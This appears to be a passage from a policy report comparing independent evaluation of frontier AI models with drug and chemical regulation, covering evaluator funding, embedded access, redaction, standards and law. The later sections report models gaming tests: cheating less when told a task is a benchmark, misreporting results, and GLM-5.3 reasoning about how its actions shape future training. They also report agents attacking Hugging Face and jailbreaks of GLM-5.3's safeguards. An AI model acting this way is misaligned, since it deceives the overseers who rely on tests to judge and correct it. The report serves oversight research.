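Drug reviewers have a legal right to see a company's data, whereas most outside evaluators of AI can see a developer's data only if the developer agrees. The table shows how the six tasks are divided between developers and outsiders for the most capable AI models, as of December 2026.

| Task | Developers | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the method | Choose their own safety tests and warning thresholds | Design their own tests, within a scope agreed with the developer |
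| Paying for tests | Pay for their own tests and some outside ones | Donors and taxpayers pay for the rest |
| Running tests | Run most of them | Run some, on models the developer lets them use |
| Checking the data | Hold all the records | See the records the developer shares |
| Judging the result | Publish their own risk reports | Publish their own conclusions, sometimes with evidence removed |
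| Deciding on release | Usually decide | Advise |

An AI developer keeps a large part of all six tasks, whereas a pesticide company mainly pays for the tests and runs them. Kalkar and colleagues add that developers have limited what evaluators could learn about a model and given them very little time to test it.

### Who pays the evaluators?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and wealthy individuals, and a little comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But the companies let it use their models extensively for free, and it needs this for both its research and its tests.

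Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied who controlled the money, computers and models behind twelve African evaluation projects. They counted a grant as the evaluator's own resource, but free credits from a provider as only partly its own, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, METR controls its budget but not all of its equipment, because providers give it some for free.

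Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. It says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and it bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire another evaluator next time, just as a drug company can switch contract laboratories.

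The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) studies how auditors should examine AI companies, but does not test models itself. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 with $7.5 million from donors. It has proposed four levels of assurance, the highest of which would be strong enough for rival governments to rely on. Unlike METR, AVERI has accepted donations from people who work at the leading developers, though not from their executives.

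Governments have their own evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has received about £66 million a year in public money, far more than most private evaluators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. Neither needs fees from developers, but they are not regulators, and both have relied on voluntary agreements for early access to models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such agreements. When the British institute first published test results, in May 2024, it identified the five models by colours instead of names. CAISI did not need permission to test the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, because DeepSeek had released them for anyone to download. It published a critical evaluation of them in 2025.

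Smaller countries depend on larger ones as well as on developers. Adan and colleagues looked at three joint tests by an international network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. Its researchers were credited as co-authors, but that credit does not by itself enable them to repeat the test.

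### Moving in with the developers

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and much of the danger depends on how the company supervises the model, which a tester cannot see from outside. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident arose much earlier in development than the stage outsiders normally tested.

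For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to giving a resident team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Both companies also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

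Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The six researchers have company laptops, desks, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, and METR takes no payment.

Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges is right about the authority. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR can only report what it finds. A good report can still be useful without legal power behind it, because employees, investors and legislators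 can act on it. The objection is strongest against anyone who treats METR's presence as a substitute for a regulator.

Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting company that is building a full evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues count this among the evaluations that developers commission and pay for. In December 2025 the two companies also announced a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on it. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive easily without Anthropic's business, but a critical report might make Claude harder for it to sell. The American Medical Association was in a similar position when it awarded its seal to companies that advertised in its journal.

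OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
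- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

Goodfire's work with OpenAI is hard to describe as an independent evaluation. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked much like contract work, and passed on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

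Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Employees can look around, follow a hunch and ask for another file, whereas OpenAI's assessors get the resources that it agrees each assessment needs. METR may set its own priorities, but only within the training run that it and OpenAI have selected. Even an excellent evaluator may miss a problem in the next run if it can examine only one.

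A dispute over access had already begun by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that researchers from Nightingale warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo could discuss the limits publicly because it had insisted on the right to do so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. Robert Kehoe's laboratory, which kept much of its work for lead companies in confidential reports, had no such arrangement. If Apollo's final report says it found no subversion, readers will at least know whether limits on access restricted where Apollo could look.

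### What can they publish?

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside study so far of work inside an AI company. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI did much of the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing.

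METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of its evidence was that Anthropic's version of a combined index of test scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR was free to publish a result that made its main estimate look less certain, which is a good sign, but the example also shows how an evaluator can end up relying on a developer's own measure.

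Readers cannot check the rest so easily. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, since a report meant to reduce risk should not speed up a race between developers. METR could still say that Anthropic had made cuts, list the kinds of evidence that were missing, and explain which conclusions depended on that evidence.

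Anthropic's terms for resident evaluators seem to give it a narrower right to cut material. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the company cannot veto publication and can require cuts only in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. If Anthropic keeps to these terms, its next set of cuts should be easier to challenge than cuts made under a general right to remove anything confidential.

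FDA also keeps trade secrets out of the reviews it publishes. But its reviewers have seen the evidence, and FDA can refuse to approve a drug even if no outsider ever sees why. METR has no such power, so it has to persuade people, most of whom have not seen its best evidence. A redaction can therefore take away much of METR's influence, even if it would hardly weaken FDA.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic therefore allowed at least one unwelcome judgement to be published, but we can't tell from one case how it would treat a finding that threatened a major release.

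According to Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask for cuts to protect confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI's terms also contain an unusual restriction that stops Apollo from publishing what it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo can see the gap in the logs, it can report it. If it has no access to those logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that it declined and how this limits the conclusions.

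There is a case for this rule, because employees can be mistaken and a company should not have to answer for office gossip. But employees' remarks often show an auditor where to look. The rule does great damage only if evaluators can't use the records to follow up these remarks, so it makes OpenAI's limits on access more important.

### The first standard for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published the first standard for this work, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in 2025. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators need at least to be able to ask the model any question, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and the freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

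AEF-1 also has rules on conflicts of interest. They include a check on whether evaluators work for the developer, and a duty to disclose whether one of its competitors owns part of the evaluating organisation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in them:

- The employment check misses people who recently left the developer, used to consult for it, or have a job offer from it.
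- A competitor has to be disclosed as an owner, but nothing expressly stops it from controlling the evaluator.
- The rules are weak on family, friends and former colleagues.
- An evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- Evaluators may soften a report because they hope to be invited back.

To show how the gaps combine, Bak-Coleman imagines an AI company founder who gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. The charity of the company's main investor funds the organisation. Midway through the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

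A loophole that a dishonest evaluator could exploit is not evidence that real evaluators have done so, and some evaluators' own policies are stricter than AEF-1, so Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling evaluations under these rules "clearly captured". But the gap over job offers is serious. Many of FDA's former cancer-drug reviewers went on to work for drug companies, and AI developers can offer far higher salaries than a nonprofit. The forum could close most of these gaps by rewriting a few clauses, but it can do little about evaluators' hope of being invited back as long as developers decide whom to invite.

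After the September pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories. Under its conditions, developers should host several evaluators with different expertise. They should not own or govern these organisations, have other significant business with them, or make any payment that depends on the findings. Apollo's ordinary fees would be acceptable under these conditions, but Accenture's role in selling Claude probably would not.

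### A small circle

METR grew out of a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later worked for the US government's AI safety institute. In 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, and that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such close ties to a client would have to step aside.

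Critics have also pointed to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has put a lot of money and talent into reducing the risks of AI. Some White House officials and AI executives told Axios that existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies.

METR replied that it takes no money from the leading developers, and that Christiano joined OpenAI's board only after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety researchers added that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to judge its models. This last point is strong and also applies to FDA's reviewers. But the need for expertise justifies hiring former employees more than it justifies letting people investigate their friends. METR's reply about dates doesn't fully address the concern either, since a couple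 may know about a possible appointment before it happens.

Friendship with developers might make evaluators lenient, while a shared fear of AI could make them look harder for signs of danger. That fear probably affects which dangers they look for more than how hard they look. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes, and Apollo concentrates on models that scheme against their developers. Kalkar and colleagues complain that evaluation has come to focus on catastrophes and the largest developers, at the expense of everyday harms where people use AI, such as in screening job applicants. Eric Syphard, who runs AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations also miss how often models write insecure software. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so he has an interest in saying this, but the gap is easy to check.

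FDA's pharmacologists had a similar blind spot about harms that appeared after approval, and it did not require corruption. Recruiting evaluators from other fields would reduce such blind spots more than stricter conflict-of-interest rules would.

### What does the law require?

American legislators have started to create a legal role for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. The table is based on the survey by Kalkar and colleagues.

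| Law or bill | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Pilot in which the state can choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its standards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | State designates IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods |
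| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | CAISI would license most of the IVOs that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Large frontier developers would face an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce |

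California's SB 813 controls who may call themselves an independent verification organisation (IVO), but does not require any developer to use one. It could still be useful, because insurers or large customers might start asking for a designated evaluator's report. But a developer could pass over the strictest evaluators and hire a more lenient state-approved one. Virginia is studying whether to use IVOs at all, and an Ohio bill would offer them a voluntary licence.

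Illinois goes furthest, requiring large developers to have an outside audit from 2028. This is much weaker than drug law, which requires approval before sale. An audit requirement is more like the Good Laboratory Practice rules, because it makes someone check but doesn't settle what happens if they find a problem. The Illinois audits also concern catastrophic risks, so they will do little about the narrow focus that Kalkar and colleagues criticise.

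The FRONTIER AI Act would bring the most frequent checks, but the US Congress has not passed it. In September the White House preferred to let the industry regulate itself under a voluntary framework. One official told Axios that worried companies had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". That is true of a single company, but it may lose customers to its rivals if it slows down alone. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, approved of the companies' openness but said it should not depend on their goodwill.

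The European Union has gone further than the United States in giving officials powers of their own. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. For the most capable models, signatories must use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help train more.

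The Act applies whether or not a developer signs. From August 2026 it allows the European Commission to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. METR has a contract to help the AI Office work out how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The Commission's powers are much closer to a drug regulator's than those in any law the American states have passed, although a developer does not need the Commission's approval before it starts selling a model. The Act also largely excludes models that a company uses only internally, where Apollo thinks some of the worst risks may arise.

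## Where does the comparison between AI and drugs or chemicals fail?

American and European developers can release an AI model without an official's approval. Even if legislators wanted to require approval, it might not work for AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) identified six conditions that make approval regulation feasible for drugs, and doubted that AI met them yet. They thought this might change, because the law had helped to create several of these conditions for drugs.

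| Condition | Drugs | AI in December 2026 | What a law could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A molecule, which the law classes as new or not | A base model that companies retrain, adapt and sell in several versions | A rule on which changes need a new evaluation |
| Identifiable firms | The sponsor that applies for approval | A few well-known developers, and many companies that adapt their models | One company legally responsible for each model |
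| Tests that measure risk | Known harms and established ways to measure them | Many tests, but no accepted way to turn a score into a risk | Incident reports and standard tests, though not the missing science |
| Visible testing | FDA, doctors and hospitals know about trials | Developers can test in private | A register of tests, and inspection of records |
| Visible development | Doctors and insurers would notice an unapproved medicine | Large training runs need large data centres, but later changes are easier to hide | Notice before large training runs |
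| Manageable industry | Many firms, but few working on any one disease | Few leading developers, with rivals only months behind | Agreements between countries |

### What counts as one product?

The FDA approves a particular molecule for particular uses, and the molecule stays the same, so a trial from twenty years ago is still evidence about the tablets a pharmacist sells today. Regulators can also combine the experience of thousands of patients, because they all took the same drug.

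It is much harder to say what counts as one AI model than what counts as one drug or chemical. Anthropic sells a single model under two names. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity than Claude Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted customers. The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a new model, although it has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributed the improvements, including a 50 per cent higher score on its own coding test, to further training (TechNode, 2026).

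Customers then add their own instructions and tools. A model that can only answer questions cannot delete a company's files, but the same model can if an engineer connects it to the company's servers.

A filter placed in front of a model can greatly change its test results. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, its score on one debugging test fell from 86.2 to 25.9. In a personal blog post, *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, Saxton (2026) explains that only three of the twelve tasks reached the model. A new safety filter sent the other nine to a different model, and the benchmark scored each of those as zero. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought that Fable had become much less capable.

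The FDA already faces part of this problem with medical software. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reported in April that most of the AI devices the agency had authorised used fixed algorithms and none used generative AI. Since 2022, American law has let device makers get a plan for future changes approved in advance, so that they don't need a new application for every update. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review article, recommends such plans and continual monitoring, because a medical AI's performance can drift as its data, tools and underlying model change. Advance plans work best when the company can predict what an update will do, but developers of general-purpose models often discover new abilities only after training.

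They also release new models quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced those models ten weeks after version 5.1. At that rate, a developer would release about four versions during the FDA's ten-month review of an ordinary drug, and about ten during a two-year rat study. Outside testers already struggle to keep up. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 the day the model was released, but its observations were nearly seven weeks old and came from an early snapshot.

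### Who is responsible, and who would notice?

Under drug law, the company that submits the application is the sponsor and answers for the drug, whether or not it discovered the molecule. Legislators could similarly make one company answer for each AI model. But a company that adapts someone else's model may not know enough about it to test it properly, and the original developer may not want to share its secrets.

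A regulator can recall a batch of tablets, but it could not recall every copy of an AI model after the developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone can then copy and modify the model. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so they had an interest in this result.

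GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly rivals can catch up. Five months after Anthropic announced a model that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Strict rules in one country would therefore give its citizens limited protection. Carpenter and Ezell point out that countries do not always compete for the weakest rules: European drug regulators once demanded less evidence than FDA, but gradually moved towards its standards. That history is only partly reassuring for AI, because most European patients take medicines that European officials have approved, whereas a criminal in Europe can use a model from anywhere.

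The development of the largest models would be easier to detect, because training them takes huge amounts of chips and electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before their largest training runs. As risks grew, the government could also require a risk assessment, and eventually require companies to get its approval. But a rule that covered only new base models would have missed the improvements in GLM-5.3.

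AI testing is harder to observe than drug testing. A drug trial involves doctors, hospitals and patients, and the company must tell FDA about it before it starts. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers without any outsider knowing, and may not document the results. A law could require developers to register their tests, but inspectors would need access to the computers' logs to find unregistered ones. FDA has trouble enforcing testing obligations even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

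### From a test score to a risk

Drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, and doctors have blood tests for liver damage and know how it can progress. AI evaluators have no comparable list of harms. They often use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers mostly try things they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of well-defined risks and large samples is perhaps the greatest obstacle to approving AI the way the FDA approves drugs.

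Some tests have also become too easy. In June 2026, METR gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). By November, a METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was warning that such abilities were getting harder to measure.

Evaluators therefore depend more on what developers tell them. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. In the 1940s and 1950s, industrial toxicologists went to FDA to learn how to test their products, whereas AI developers have most of the computing power and much of the expertise,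 so outsiders have to learn from them.

Even with a good test, it is still hard to predict what will happen in real use. Toxicologists adjust a rat's dose for body weight and apply their hundredfold safety margin. This works because doses form a scale, and a smaller dose is usually safer. Nobody knows how to make an AI model's temptation to cheat a hundred times weaker, or which ordinary situation would correspond to that weaker temptation.

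Statistics can help with part of this. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 test conversations, and these are a random sample of real ones, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of real conversations (1 − 0.05^(1/1000)). At a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 cases daily. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic forecast rare behaviour across up to a thousand times more requests than they had tested. But both calculations assume that real requests resemble the tested ones. We learn little from questions about chemistry homework about how a model will manage a company's bank account.

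Evaluators can make their tests more realistic by reusing real conversations. OpenAI researchers tried this by removing the last reply from a conversation and asking a new model to write a replacement. But the developer has most of the conversations, and they don't cover jobs that nobody has yet given to an AI.

### When the model recognises the test

A rat's liver responds to a chemical the same way whether or not the rat is in an experiment. But AI models can often distinguish a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

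Cars are a closer comparison to AI models than rats are, because a car can be programmed to detect a test. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to switch on their full pollution controls only during official emissions tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

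Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. Given one random record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76 per cent of the time and the best model 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than older ones from the same company. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

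Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they could not find out how often a model notices a test on its own or changes its behaviour. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice called it "very tentative". Other researchers, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were in a test.

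Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly identify a safety test but wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured rate. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) because the model seemed to recognise the test. That decision was sensible and resembles the National Toxicology Program's verdict of "inadequate study".

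A further problem is that developers use a model's behaviour to decide how to train it. In October, Højmark and Newman (2026) described observations from routine tests at Apollo Research in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. In its written reasoning, GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its present actions might influence future training, although nothing in the test mentioned training. In some examples, it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later.

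In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals. A model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that its developers would not change those goals. Apollo did not show that GLM-5.3 was doing this, but Højmark and Newman argue that evaluators should look for such reasoning throughout training, because a test of the finished model may come too late. Toxicologists do not have this problem, because a chemical does not adapt to the results of earlier studies.

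### Harm before release

Before approval, a drug's risks fall mainly on the volunteers in its trials, and FDA can block a trial from starting. A drug that fails usually goes unused. An AI developer, by contrast, can use an unreleased model in its own business, and anyone who steals the model's weights can use it elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. If that is right, a regulator who examined models only before sale would miss the more dangerous period, when the company is using them internally.

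Tests of AI agents can also cause harm, because an agent may break into computers outside the test, a risk toxicologists do not face with laboratory rats. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. METR (2026) searched its own tests for AI agents that had attacked outsiders, and by the end of August had found no evidence of any.

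*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that approval could come earlier, and that a developer might have to make a case for a model's safety before starting to develop it. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A drug company faces a similar problem before its first trial in people, but it can study the same molecule in animals. An AI developer would have to rely on earlier models, and on its plans for keeping the new one secure and stopping it if something went wrong.

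### What AI evaluators can do that toxicologists cannot

AI evaluators also have some large advantages. A toxicologist may need nearly 700 rats in each group to detect a 1 per cent risk of cancer reliably. An AI evaluator can run the same model 700 times, and if the model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is less than one in a thousand (0.99^700). The evaluator can also start each run from exactly the same point and change a single sentence, as peralice did. A toxicologist cannot observe the same rat both with and without exposure to a chemical from the same starting point. Long tasks can still be expensive, which is why peralice tested only one change in wording.

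AI evaluators can deliberately create a badly behaved model to check their methods without risking the health of animals or patients. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment that used a positive control, a model trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. When researchers altered the model's internal activity during a test, it behaved as it did with real users.

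That experiment relied on another advantage: researchers can examine a model's internal activity while it is working. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple statistical method could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones. Anthropic uses similar tools in its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's figures for Mythos 5.2, which show that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, internal activity linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36 per cent. But Anthropic did not explain how much the model's choices had changed, or in which direction. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because they need the company's permission to look inside its models.

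Tests of AI models produce far more transcripts than people can read, so evaluators use AI models to grade them. In Anthropic's audits, for example, an AI judge scored the evidence of test awareness. Carpenter (2024) predicted in an early draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that much of AI regulation might consist of developers and models monitoring one another. Anthropic's risk report already includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the report's assessment.

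AI graders can make the same mistakes. When Li and colleagues asked six models to judge records of real use, all six rated those written by Claude models as more like real use than the others. The writer's identity explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference. The models favoured their own family only slightly, so replacing a developer's grader with a competitor's would not have removed this bias.

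Human readers make mistakes too. When a grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Evaluators can reduce both kinds of error by comparing graders with one another and having people examine the cases where the graders disagree, as a second pathologist can re-examine a disputed slide.

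### Closer to chemicals than to drugs

In some ways, AI models are more like industrial chemicals than drugs. A drug company tests its product for a particular disease, but the maker of a solvent may not know whether its customers will put it in paint, glue or cleaning fluid. European chemicals law requires manufacturers to assess the known uses of chemicals they make in larger amounts. A customer with a different use must tell the supplier or assess it independently. Legislators could similarly divide responsibility between AI developers and the companies that adapt their models.

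Chemical regulators are also used to judging a new substance by similar ones. The EPA predicts a chemical's effects partly this way, and METR used trends in earlier models to judge Mythos 5.1. This saves time, but it can fail when a small change has a large effect. The European Union asks for more data on a chemical as the quantity rises, and its AI Act similarly presumes that models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power need stricter rules. Neither quantity nor computing power measures how dangerous a product is, but both help officials decide where to look first. American law also requires notice before a company starts *making* a new chemical, a rule that would suit products that can do harm before anyone sells them.

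Chemicals are also a discouraging precedent because tens of thousands were already in use by the time Congress acted. Carpenter and Ezell hope that regulators can learn by trying lighter rules on AI first, but they acknowledge that some catastrophes may be hard to recover from. Drug regulators took most of a century to develop their methods, and they could try again after each disaster, however terrible.

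## Which institutional features would protect a science of AI behaviour?

Legislators could make AI evaluation more independent by adopting only some parts of drug approval, such as access to records or a fee that every developer must pay. The table lists ten features that might limit developers' influence and rates the historical evidence for each. "Strong" means evaluation clearly went better with the feature than without it in otherwise similar cases. "Weak" means there are few relevant cases and they conflict.

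| Feature | Main historical evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to submit evidence | EPA's powers over pesticides and over industrial chemicals | Strong |
| Access to raw records | Industrial Bio-Test; FDA's antidepressant reviews | Strong |
| Registration of tests in advance | Antidepressant trials before and after registration | Moderate |
| Assignment of evaluators by a third party | Pollution audits in India; GRAS panels picked by companies | Strong, but from another field |
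| Pooled compulsory fees | FDA's user fees | Moderate |
| Right to publish | Kehoe's laboratory and Golberg's institute | Moderate |
| Conflict and cooling-off rules | Patent examiners and financial regulators who changed sides | Weak |
| Several competing evaluators | Patterson's challenge to Kehoe; credit ratings before 2008 | Mixed |
| Public laboratory that invents methods | FDA's Division of Pharmacology | Moderate |
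| Training and careers outside developers | The toxicology profession | Moderate |

### Getting the evidence

The EPA's experience shows the value of a legal duty to submit evidence. The agency got full sets of studies from pesticide makers, who had this duty, but hardly any from the makers of most industrial chemicals. An AI law would have to apply the duty when a developer starts using a model internally, which is earlier than drug law applies it, and again after major retraining.

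Europe's code of practice says that developers of the riskiest models need to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). But every design in this section faces an objection repeated in Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities*, that even a completely reliable warning matters only if someone has to act on it. A draft bill from Anthropic, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Few inconclusive results would meet that standard, so any doubt would favour the developer, as it did with industrial chemicals after 1976.

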